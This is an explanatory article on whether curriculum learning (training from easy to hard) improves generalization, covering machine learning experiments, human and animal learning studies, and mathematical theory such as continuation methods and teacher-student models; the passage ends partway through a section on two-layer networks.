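# Curriculum learning: does training from easy to hard improve generalization?

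## What a curriculum is and how one is specified

Curriculum learning trains a machine learning model on examples whose difficulty changes on a schedule, usually from easy to hard. The idea comes from schools and animal training, where teachers start with simple tasks and build up to complex ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the practice, defined it formally, and suggested that a good order might both shorten training and bring the model to a better end point. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) summed up the following decade of experiments on whether it helps as "yes, but not always". Part of the trouble, according to *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that studies measure difficulty in different ways and train under different conditions, so their results are hard to compare.

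### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes those numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent. At each update the training program picks a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

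w ← w − η·g

Here w denotes the parameters, g the gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times, and one full pass through the data is an epoch.

Training usually uses uniform sampling, which draws each batch at random from the whole training set, so a hard example is as likely to appear at the start as at the end. Researchers measure curricula against this baseline.

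### Score, pace and direction

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, split a curriculum into two functions. The scoring function gives each example a number, higher for harder examples. The pacing function sets how many examples from the list sorted by score are available at each point in training. Training then draws each batch at random from the available examples. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, list a third ingredient, the direction. It can be easiest first, hardest first (an anti-curriculum) or random (a random curriculum).

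Scores can be computed in many ways. Hacohen and Weinshall trained a classifier on features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and used the classifier's confidence on each image as the score. They also tried a "self-taught" score, for which they trained a network normally, ranked the images by its confidence, and then used that ranking to train the same network again from scratch. Wu and colleagues considered the loss of a reference model, and also the epoch after which a network never gets the example wrong again. Their pacing functions have two settings, the fraction of the data available at the start and the fraction of training that passes before all the data is available.

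Suppose the training set is eight arithmetic problems, A to H, with difficulty scores from 1 to 8. The pacing function makes two problems available for the first 100 updates, four for the next 100 and all eight for the last 100. The random curriculum uses the shuffled order F, C, H, A, D, G, B, E.

| Updates | Curriculum | Anti-curriculum | Random curriculum | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
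| 1–100 | A, B | H, G | F, C | A to H |
| 101–200 | A, B, C, D | H, G, F, E | F, C, H, A | A to H |
| 201–300 | A to H | A to H | A to H | A to H |

With one problem per update, the curriculum learner trains on A and B about 88 times each, on C and D about 38 times each, and on each of the four hardest problems 12 or 13 times. Under uniform sampling, it would train on every problem about 38 times. This kind of curriculum therefore changes both when and how often the learner sees each problem, and a plain comparison with uniform sampling cannot separate the two effects.

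The random curriculum enlarges its training set exactly as the curriculum does, but without regard to difficulty. If it does as well as the curriculum, the gain comes from the growth of the set rather than the difficulty ranking. Hacohen and Weinshall warn that a small early training set acts much like a higher learning rate, so a fair test has to tune the rate separately for each condition. They reran an earlier experiment by Weinshall's group because it lacked this tuning.

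### The 2009 definition

The formal definition of Bengio and colleagues is more general than a sorted list. Let P(z) be the target distribution, meaning the mix of examples z that the model should eventually learn from. Let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At each value of λ every example has a weight Wλ(z) between 0 and 1, and the training distribution is the reweighted target:

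Qλ(z) ∝ Wλ(z)·P(z)

The sequence of distributions Qλ is a curriculum if it meets these conditions:

- The entropy of Qλ rises as λ rises. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the examples become more diverse.
- The weight of every example stays the same or rises as λ rises. Nothing that has come in goes out again.
- At λ = 1 every weight is 1, so that Q₁ = P and training ends on the full target distribution.

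The curriculum column of the table meets the definition. Weights are 1 for available problems and 0 for the rest, and the entropy of an even choice among two, four and eight problems is 1, 2 and 3 bits. The anti-curriculum and the random curriculum meet it equally well, because its conditions don't involve difficulty. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves "easy" undefined. The scoring function has to supply all the knowledge about what is easy. With a badly chosen score, a curriculum still meets the definition, but there is no reason to expect it to help.

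The conditions also exclude many schedules that researchers now call curricula. In the main easy-to-hard schedule of *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), each phase of training presents a single difficulty level, harder than the last. Applied to the eight problems, this schedule would train on A and B, then C and D, then E to H. The weight of A would fall to zero after the first stage, and training would not end on the full set. Wang and colleagues collect looser definitions that allow such schedules. The loosest counts any planned change in the training setup as a curriculum, including growth of the network itself. *Curriculum Learning: A Survey* (Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes curricula over the data, the model, the task and the performance measure, though most of the methods it reviews schedule data.

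### Whose difficulty, and when to measure it

Some scores depend only on the problem. Mordig and colleagues count the inference steps in an arithmetic word problem, or the characters in a knights-and-knaves puzzle, where some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Other scores also depend on the model. Jia and colleagues use perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Another such score is the success rate p, the share of a model's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct.

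The two kinds of score can rank the same problems differently. *Progressive Mastery* (2025) took a mathematics dataset with preset difficulty labels and relabelled the problems by each model's own performance. Curricula built on the new labels gave better results than those built on the preset ones, across several model sizes.

A model also changes as it trains, so a difficulty score based on a model depends on when it is measured. Hacohen and Weinshall distinguish difficulty for the "target hypothesis", roughly a fully trained model, from difficulty for the "current hypothesis", the network as it stands. Methods that rank examples by the current network disagree about which to use, with self-paced learning favouring the easy ones and hard example mining the hardest. Earlier theory from Weinshall's group could reconcile these methods, because it holds that training benefits both from examples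 that are easy for the target hypothesis and from examples that are hard for the current one.

A schedule can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed schedule is complete before training starts. Wu and colleagues call their own framework "inherently limited" because its fixed schedule cannot respond to what the model has learned. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call a schedule adaptive if it depends on quantities that exist only during training, such as the learner's progress on its current task. Adaptive schedules are more flexible but harder to study, because the data then depend on the model. Jia and colleagues used only fixed schedules so that any difference in results would come from the order alone.

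### What a schedule can change

A schedule may change how fast a model learns without changing its final performance. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) compared a curriculum with a control that kept the pacing but not the difficulty ranking. The curriculum was ahead at matched stages, most clearly early on, and the gap narrowed as the full dataset came in. Stopping such a run early would therefore show a gain in accuracy that might nearly disappear with more training. Narvekar and colleagues list separate measures for speed and final performance, including the time a learner needs to reach a set level and its performance after convergence. They also ask whether the time spent on easy tasks should count toward training time. If it is left out, a curriculum can look fast on the final task for that reason alone.

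Final accuracy is usually measured on new problems of the same kind and difficulty as the training data, but it can also be measured on problems harder than any in training, which is a much more demanding test. Mordig and colleagues, for example, trained models on word problems of one to five inference steps and tested them on problems of six to eighteen. Tests labelled "out-of-distribution" are not always harder than the training data. Jia and colleagues used the label for four benchmarks from outside their training source, and an untreated baseline scored 73% on one of them, against 51% on the in-distribution data. A curriculum eventually includes hard examples with known answers, whereas in easy-only training the model sees hard problems only at test time.

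The last outcome is forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, work out when to expect it. Suppose one update uses examples of difficulty j, with gradient gⱼ. For a small step, the loss on difficulty i changes by approximately

ΔLᵢ ≈ −η·(gᵢ·gⱼ)

where gᵢ·gⱼ is the dot product of the two gradients. If it is positive, training on level j also improves level i. If it is negative, level i gets worse. On Sudoku, Ding and Ye found that training on the hardest puzzles kept lowering the loss on easier ones, so a schedule could leave the easy puzzles behind safely. On code and on synthetic mathematics problems the carry-over was much weaker, and a model that moved on to the hardest level needed some of the old material mixed back in.

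*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares training in stages with training on mixed data, although its stages differ in subject rather than difficulty. The developers trained a small language model on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. It scored 25.0% on a programming benchmark after the code stage and 12.2% after the mathematics stage. A second model, trained on the same data mixed together, scored 29.3%. On grade-school mathematics problems without tools, the staged model scored higher, 21.9% to 17.6%.

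### Order effects and composition effects

That comparison shows an order effect, which is a difference in results caused by when the model sees the examples, with the examples and training budget held fixed. The same reordering helped one skill and damaged another. A composition effect is a difference caused by which difficulty levels are in the training data, regardless of their order. For example, dropping the hardest tenth of a dataset may help because those examples contain errors, and the benefit would remain if the rest were shuffled.

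In the eight-problem example, a strict test of order would shuffle the 300 draws that the curriculum learner received and train a second model on them. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) ran a test of this kind on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. It took three curricula under which the model had peaked partway through and then declined, shuffled the text that the model had seen before each peak, and retrained on it. The shuffled subset beat uniform sampling over all the text, which points to a composition effect. The ordered version did better still, which points to an additional order effect. The evidence for the order effect is weaker, because the paper chose these settings and stopping points by looking at where the ordered runs had done best.

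Jia and colleagues tested order more directly by fixing a set of 20,000 mathematics problems and changing only the sequence. Even then, the optimizer can complicate the comparison. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimizers keep, carries traces of earlier batches into later updates, and that experiments rarely separate this from the effect of the sampling.

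### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a numerical reward rather than the right answer. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation, to increase its expected total reward. For a language model, an attempt is usually a written solution, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. Because the learner produces its own training data, the idea of an order effect is more complicated. As Narvekar and colleagues explain, what a learner picks up on one task shapes the experience it collects on the next. An experimenter can therefore present the same tasks in a different order but cannot hold the learner's attempts fixed.

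A sparse reward arrives only on full success. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard form, a reward of one for reaching a goal and zero otherwise. A near miss therefore teaches the learner no more than any other failure. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, a learner acting at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. With thirty choices it succeeds about once in a billion, and with three, once in eight. With sparse rewards, an easier task may be what allows learning to start at all. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, even a very hard example comes with its answer, so the model can learn something from it.

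*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many of the language-model experiments use. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the group had 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update makes the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing from the question, apart from the effect of a penalty term that keeps it close to a reference version. At a success rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail about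 85% of the time, while at 50%, all 16 succeed or all 16 fail on only about one question in 33,000.

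## Evidence from human and animal learning

Psychologists had studied training order for decades before Bengio and colleagues proposed curricula for machines in 2009. Psychology experiments support some kinds of easy-to-hard training, but other researchers failed to replicate two of the best-known results.

### Shaping and easy discriminations

The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught animals complex behaviour by shaping, which means rewarding successively closer approximations to the desired behaviour. A pigeon that never pecks a disc cannot earn food for pecking it, so the trainer first rewards it for turning towards the disc, then for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. Without these steps the pigeon would face a sparse reward, so shaping carries over most directly to reinforcement learning.

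Animals also learn fine distinctions better after coarse ones. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* recounts that Pavlov showed this in dogs. Lawrence's 1952 work with rats made "transfer along a continuum" a standard topic. Rats that began with an easy difference in brightness did better on a hard one than rats that trained only on the hard one, even though the first group had spent less time on the hard one. Later experimenters found the same effect in pigeons and octopuses.

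This design does not isolate order. One group saw easy examples and the other never did, so the gain could be a composition effect.

Lawrence thought the easy version taught the animal which feature to attend to. Others argued that whatever an animal learns about two very different stimuli spreads to similar stimuli. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* concludes that attention cannot explain the whole benefit.

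Practising on easy examples can improve performance on hard ones, but less than practising on the hard ones directly. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people practised telling apart dot patterns that differed in spiral angle. One group practised on an easy pair (10° and 80°) and the other on a hard pair (35° and 55°). After three sessions, both groups had improved on the hard pair, but the group that had practised on it improved more.

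### Scaffolding

In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped children aged three to five to build a tower of blocks. The three-year-olds did about a tenth of the work unaided, the four-year-olds half and the five-year-olds three quarters. The paper called the tutor's help scaffolding. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, lists its six parts:

- winning the child's interest
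- simplifying the task
- keeping the child on course
- pointing out critical features
- controlling frustration
- demonstrating solutions

Psychologists later connected scaffolding with the zone of proximal development, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance. According to Stone, the 1976 paper did not explicitly refer to Vygotsky, and Courtney Cazden made the connection in 1979.

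Machine learning papers often cite these ideas in support of curricula, but a curriculum covers only a small part of them. It changes which problems the learner sees, whereas a scaffolding tutor can keep the problem the same and change the amount of help in response to each move the child makes. In his 2002 lecture *The Why? What? When? and How of Tutoring*, Wood said that tutors must fade their role, "ultimately remaining mute and inactive". A sorted list of arithmetic problems provides no help that could be withdrawn. Mordig and colleagues remark that language models do not benefit from scaffolding as people do.

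The evidence for scaffolding has also weakened. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues tested it by teaching 32 three-year-olds, in four groups of eight, to build a puzzle. For one group, the experimenter gave more explicit help after a failure and less after a success. The other groups' help was not adjusted this way. The first group then did best at building the same puzzle alone, although Stone notes that nobody had measured the children's skill beforehand.

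Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the 1978 experiment in a preregistered study of 285 three-year-olds and found no benefit from the responsive help. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that the three comparison groups performed much as they had in 1978. Only the original eight children with responsive help stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than their modern counterparts. With so few children, that difference could be due to chance.

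The replication tested one simple rule on one age group. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, lead author Nienke Smit says scaffolding "doesn't work as well as was believed", but does not conclude that it never works. Stone also describes a 1993 experiment in which 32 third-graders who received responsive help learned a balance-scale task faster and retained it better than 32 who did not. Many adaptive curricula use a rule of the same form as the 1978 experiment's, raising difficulty after success and lowering it after failure. Such rules may still work for networks, but the 1978 experiment is no longer good evidence for them.

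### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, studied training order in a neural network as a model of how children learn language. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a sentence. The network reads one word at a time and feeds its internal state back in as memory. The sentences came from an artificial language with relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to remember that the subject was "boys".

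When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. He then divided training into five phases, each with 10,000 sentences and five epochs. The share of complex sentences rose from zero in the first phase to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100%. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well.

Elman saw a flaw in the comparison with children, who hear every kind of adult sentence from the beginning while their memory and attention span grow. In a second simulation, he used the full language throughout but limited the network's memory. He wiped its internal state after every three or four words at first, and less often in later phases. The network again succeeded, although the first phase took 12 epochs instead of five. Elman suggested that limited memory might help children learn language rather than hinder them.

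Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce Elman's finding that networks needed staged training. They wrote six versions of a similar grammar, which differed in how much the meaning of a relative clause constrained the noun it described. For each version they trained 20 networks in stages and 20 on the complex mixture from the start, all for 26 epochs. The staged networks did not do better on any version. They were at a particular disadvantage on the version with no such constraints, which was the most like Elman's.

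Elman started with connection weights within 0.001 of zero and used a learning rate of 0.1. Rohde and Plaut used starting weights between -1 and 1, a learning rate of 0.004, momentum and a different loss. They chose these settings after a wide search for ones that worked. Their experiment therefore shows that a very similar network could learn the full language once tuned, but not that Elman's own network could have. Rohde and Plaut argue that such networks learn simple regularities before complex ones even when the training data are mixed, so nobody has to order the data for them.

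Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, also disputed a theoretical reason for thinking that language learners need special conditions. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can master most interesting classes of language from correct sentences alone. His proof allows the sentences to be presented in virtually any way, but real speech has stable statistics. A learner who predicts the next word can use them, because an expected word that never comes is evidence against the rule that predicted it.

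The dispute gives machine learning researchers another reason to tune the baseline as carefully as the curriculum, because staged training can compensate for a network's poor settings.

### The 85% rule

Neither Elman nor Rohde and Plaut asked how hard the examples should be at a given moment. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived an answer for tasks with two possible responses, such as judging whether a cloud of dots drifts left or right. Let Δ be the true strength of the evidence, so that a larger Δ means an easier example. The learner perceives h = Δ + n, where n is random noise with standard deviation σ, and answers according to the sign of h. It makes an error when the noise outweighs the evidence. If β = 1/σ measures the learner's skill, the error rate is

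ER = F(−βΔ)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Learning means raising β. As β rises, the error rate falls at a speed of Δ·p(βΔ), where p is the density of the scaled noise. This speed is low for very hard examples, because Δ is close to zero and a little more skill barely improves a guess. It is also low for very easy ones, because few errors remain to remove. For Gaussian noise the peak lies at βΔ = 1, which gives an error rate of F(−1), or 15.87%. The best training accuracy is therefore about 84%, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%.

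The best evidence strength, Δ = 1/β, shrinks as the learner's skill β grows, so examples should get harder at a pace that keeps the learner's error rate constant. Under this rule, skill grows as the square root of training time, whereas at a fixed difficulty it grows only as the square root of the logarithm of time.

The derivation assumes a learner that follows the gradient of its own error rate, one example at a time, and training that changes the amount of noise but not its shape. The optimal accuracy falls to 82% for Laplacian noise and 75% for Cauchy noise, which produce extreme values more often than Gaussian noise. Wilson and colleagues leave open what happens with batches of examples or more than two answers. GRPO, for instance, has a different target success rate, about 50%.

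Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of a one-layer network, a two-layer network and a model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. The two-layer network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, or into low and high. After 5,000 trials, its test accuracy was highest when it had trained at or near the predicted error rate, and was around ten points higher there than at the worst error rate. These results concern learning speed within a fixed number of trials. The study trained no people or animals, so the rule is better established for simple networks than for classrooms, where it is often applied.

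### Blocked and interleaved practice

Accuracy during practice can also be a poor guide to how much people learn. The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory. A common example is interleaved practice, in which students mix several types of problem instead of finishing one type before starting the next. Interleaving regroups the problems without changing their difficulty, but it conflicts with the idea that early practice should always feel easy.

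Whether mixing examples helps people learn depends on the material. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) describes an experiment with 25 coloured animals, each with a place on a grid. Colour determined one coordinate and the kind of animal determined the other. People studied nine of the 25 and generalised better when they saw all the examples of one colour together and all the examples of one animal together than when they saw the same nine shuffled. In categorisation tasks without a simple rule like this, people did better with interleaved examples.

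People and neural networks can respond to the same training order in opposite ways. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) considers a task in which people learned which events follow which in two contexts. People did better when the contexts came in blocks than when they were mixed. A standard recurrent network did better with mixing, probably because each new block overwrote what it had learned from the last. A modified network with a built-in bias toward the current context continuing matched the human results. Human results on blocking therefore don't transfer to an ordinary network, which is much more prone to forgetting.

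### The same sequence for people and networks

Few researchers have given people and networks the same curriculum. Singh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn*, taught 242 people to recognise five families of unfamiliar objects, one family after another. The orders that worked best for people matched those that worked best for learning algorithms more closely than random rankings did. However, only about four people tried each order, and the study varied the order of object families rather than the order of easy and hard examples.

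Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, ran a much closer test of easy-to-hard training. They taught 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Each person had 240 trials with feedback. The share of trials showing exceptions rose from zero to a half in the curriculum, fell from a half to zero in the anti-curriculum, and stayed at a quarter under uniform sampling. Every order showed each bug equally often, so any difference at the end came from the order. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a separate small network for each person on the same sequence of trials.

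The table gives the share of learners who used the full solution, the rule plus its exceptions, in the final test.

| Order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Uniform sampling | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Anti-curriculum | 19.4% | 29.2% |

People who followed the curriculum improved on both kinds of bug. The networks gained about seven points of accuracy on the exceptions but lost about two on the bugs that fit the rule. To check whether these effects came from the most recent trials, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network another 48 trials with the ordinary mix. The loss disappeared, as did the harm from the anti-curriculum, but a four-point gain on the exceptions remained.

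Their explanation is that learners settle early on a simple rule and stop representing the features it ignores, and that introducing exceptions gradually helps them recover those features. This predicts a larger benefit for learners whose earlier experience favoured simple rules. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features. After the one-feature rule, the curriculum raised the share of people using the full solution at the end of training from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the two-feature rule, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%.

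The networks followed the same pattern, but a further test suggests the explanation is incomplete. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the networks' internal representations and trained only the final layer, the curriculum still gave a benefit of about 11 points on the exceptions, but earlier training no longer affected the size of that benefit. The benefit therefore cannot depend entirely on recovering lost features.

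The match between people and networks is also partly due to how Rubruck and colleagues built the networks. They added random noise to the internal activity, partly because earlier work led them to expect curriculum effects under noise, and chose the settings that best reproduced human accuracy. But the gain on exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of noise and learning rate they tried. The networks were all tiny, with 32 hidden units, and were trained for only 240 trials. The final test used the same eight bugs as the training.

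## Mathematical accounts of why order could matter

Rubruck and colleagues' bug-sorting experiment showed that the same examples in a different order can leave a learner with a different solution. A schedule can lead training to a different end point, or to the same end point in fewer updates. Which of these is possible depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training that runs to convergence on the full data reaches the same lowest value in any order, and a curriculum can only save time. A neural network's loss is non-convex and can have many local minima, which are points lower than everything nearby but not always the lowest overall. Gradient descent usually stops at one that lies downhill from its starting point.

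### Continuation methods

Continuation methods are a long-established way of handling non-convex problems:

1. Smooth the objective so heavily that only one minimum is left.
2. Find that minimum.
3. Reduce the smoothing a little and descend again from the point just found.
4. Repeat until no smoothing is left.

The usual way to smooth a function f is to replace its value at x with its average over random points around x:

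F_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)]

Here z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The slope of the smoothed function is likewise the average of the slopes of f nearby (*Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, 2026), so narrow bumps cancel out and broad trends remain.

The function f(x) = (x − 1)²/10 − cos 2x is a broad bowl centred at 1 with ripples on it. Its lowest point is at x ≈ 0.05, where f ≈ −0.90. It has another local minimum at x ≈ 3.04, where f ≈ −0.56, and a hill where f reaches about 1.03 separates the two. Gradient descent in small steps from x = 4 moves down to x ≈ 3.04 and stops there.

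Smoothing this function keeps the shape of the bowl and multiplies the ripples by e^(−2σ²). At σ = 2 the ripples have almost vanished and the function is convex, so descent from x = 4 goes straight to its only minimum. The table shows the position of that minimum as the smoothing is reduced.

| σ | Ripple height | Minimum found | f at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
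| 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | −0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.90 |

Continuation finds the lowest point here because that point lies near the bottom of the broad bowl. It would miss the lowest point if f also had a very narrow well at x = 6, with a depth of 3 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.05. The lowest point would then be at the bottom of that well, where f is about −1.34. Smoothing at σ = 1 leaves only 5% of the well's depth, so the method would still end near 0.05.

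Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, gave a bound on how bad the end point x̂ can be:

f(x̂) ≤ w₁·f† + w₂·√α

Here f† is the minimum of the smoothed objective, and the weights w₁ and w₂ do not depend on f. The optimization complexity, α, is larger for objectives with more fine, rapid variation. If f is a sum of Gaussian bumps, α can be computed without running the method. The bound assumes that a continuous path of stationary points leads from the smoothed problem to the original one. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) points out that the analysis offers no efficient way to do the smoothing, and presents an algorithm that provably reaches the global minimum, but only for a particular family of non-convex functions.

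### Curricula as continuation

Bengio and colleagues conjectured that a curriculum works as a continuation method. Each stage weights the examples differently and so has its own loss. If the loss on easy examples is a smoothed version of the full loss, then training on them first should move the parameters towards a good minimum, and the later stages should keep them there. Bengio and colleagues also suggested that a curriculum helps because the learner wastes less time on examples that are noisy or still too hard for it.

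The conjecture has not been proved for neural networks. Gaussian smoothing averages the loss over nearby parameter values, whereas a curriculum leaves out hard examples, which need not make the loss smoother. A network's loss on a few easy examples is usually still non-convex. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) stresses that the quality of the result depends critically on the choice of easy problem and on the path from it to the real one. Mobahi and Fisher's bound also covers only the value of the objective that the method minimizes, not training speed or accuracy on new data.

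Easy data can even lead to a bad region. Suppose colour alone identifies the object in a dataset's easy images, but only shape does in the hard ones. A network that trains on the easy images first may come to ignore shape. According to Rubruck and colleagues, this is hard to undo because features that a network discards early produce almost no activation, so they receive weak gradients and the network is slow to learn to use them.

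*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) states the missing assumption. In its theorem, a curriculum needs fewer total updates if the easy problem's best parameters are closer to the target's best parameters than the starting point is, by at least a small margin, and if the easy problem is better conditioned, meaning that its loss curves more evenly in all directions. The benefit depends on how much closer the easy stage brings the parameters to the target's best, since that stage also uses updates. The theorem is about speed, and its main condition is hard to check in practice because nobody knows the target's best parameters before training.

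### Linear regression

In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) proved a result about example difficulty for linear regression with squared loss and one example per update. They define an example's difficulty, Ψ², as its loss under the best possible parameters, so an example is hard if even the best model fits it poorly. They measure progress as the expected decrease, after one update, in the squared distance between the current parameters and the best ones.

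A model with one parameter, w, shows the effect. The input is always 1, so the output is w, and the best value is w = 3. The model is at w = 1, the learning rate η is 0.1, and each example's label is 3 + Ψ or 3 − Ψ with equal probability.

- With Ψ = 0 the label is 3. The update moves w to 1.4, and the squared distance falls from 4 to 2.56, a gain of 1.44.
- With Ψ = 2 the label is 5 or 1. The update moves w to 1.8 or leaves it at 1, and the squared distance averages 2.72, a gain of 1.28.

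In general, if λ is the distance from the best value, the expected gain in this example is

4η(1 − η)λ² − 4η²Ψ²

The gain falls as difficulty rises, and by the theorem this holds for linear regression in general. The loss from difficulty grows with η², while the useful part of the gain grows roughly with η, so easy examples have almost no advantage when the learning rate is small. This is another reason to tune the learning rate separately for each schedule.

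For the second result, Weinshall and colleagues prove that among equally difficult examples, those with higher loss under the current model give faster progress, provided that the steps are small and the data satisfy a technical condition. In the example with Ψ = 2, the label 5 has a current loss of 16 and produces all the progress, while the label 1 has a current loss of 0 and produces none. The same idea motivates hard-example mining, which trains on the examples the current model gets most wrong. But the rule can fail when difficulty varies. At w = 3, current loss equals difficulty, and the examples with the highest loss push w furthest from its best value.

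These theorems predict faster learning, but Weinshall and colleagues say they imply nothing about final performance. The theorems compare one update on an easy example with one on a hard example. Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024), in *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, object that this leaves out the effect of ordering within a dataset. Taken alone, the first theorem favours easy examples throughout training rather than an easy-to-hard order. In the formula above, the useful part of the gain gets smaller as λ shrinks while the noise penalty stays the same, so clean examples matter at least as much near the end.

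Weinshall and colleagues checked the mechanism in an image-classification network by comparing the gradient from 100 examples with the gradient from the whole training set. At the start of training, the gradient from the easiest examples was much closer in direction to the full gradient than the gradient from the hardest examples was. The gap had shrunk after 10 epochs and was insignificant after 20.

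### Teacher-student networks

In a teacher-student model, a fixed "teacher" network produces the labels and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. When the number of inputs is very large, physicists can derive equations for the student's average performance. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) does this for a task that Bengio and colleagues had tried in simulation. Both networks have a single layer. The teacher uses only some of the inputs, half of them in most of the analysis. The other, irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and random noise with variance Δ = 1 in hard ones.

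The student's accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π)·arcsin( R / √(T·(Q_r + Δ·Q_i)) )

R measures how well the student's weights on the relevant inputs line up with the teacher's. T is the size of the teacher's weights, and Q_r and Q_i are the sizes of the student's weights on relevant and irrelevant inputs. If the relevant weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the teacher's and Q_i equals Q_r, the student scores 86% on easy examples and 72% on hard ones. With no weight on the irrelevant inputs, it would score 86% on both. The student must therefore learn both the right direction and which inputs to ignore, and easy examples show more clearly which inputs matter.

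Saglietti and colleagues first let the student use each example once, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and initial weights separately for each order. The curriculum then did modestly better than random order on hard examples. Anti-curricula also beat random order for some dataset sizes, and were the best choice for small datasets with few easy examples. With large initial weights, anti-curricula could do best in a wider range of cases. Saglietti and colleagues conclude that in this setting a curriculum mainly speeds up learning and has little effect on final accuracy.

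They then let the student train on each portion of the data until it converged, as is common in machine learning. The loss is convex, so the final weights depend only on the last portion, and the student keeps nothing from the easy stage. Order could help only after Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the previous stage:

(γ/2)·‖W₂ − W₁‖²

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weights in the first and second stages, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With this term, the curriculum reached higher final accuracy than the anti-curriculum in nearly all settings, and both beat training on everything at once. The benefit was largest when few inputs were relevant. When more than half were relevant, dividing the data into stages could hurt accuracy more than the ordering helped. The gain in generalization therefore requires changing the standard training loss.

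The orders in this study were chosen in advance. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, instead treated difficulty as a control that can change throughout training, and calculated the schedule that gives the lowest final error on the same kind of task. The best order can be easy, then hard, then easy again. When they optimized the learning-rate schedule together with the order, easy-to-hard was best. Comparing orders at a fixed learning rate can therefore lead to a different conclusion than tuning both.

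### Larger networks

A single-layer student has a convex loss, so it cannot be used to test whether a curriculum helps training find a better minimum. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied a two-layer network on a non-convex task. The data form four clouds in a high-dimensional space. Two opposite clouds belong to one class and the remaining two to the other, so no linear boundary can separate the classes. The network needs at least four hidden units, one aligned with each cloud. If two units align with the same cloud, another cloud may be left without a unit, and the network may never recover.

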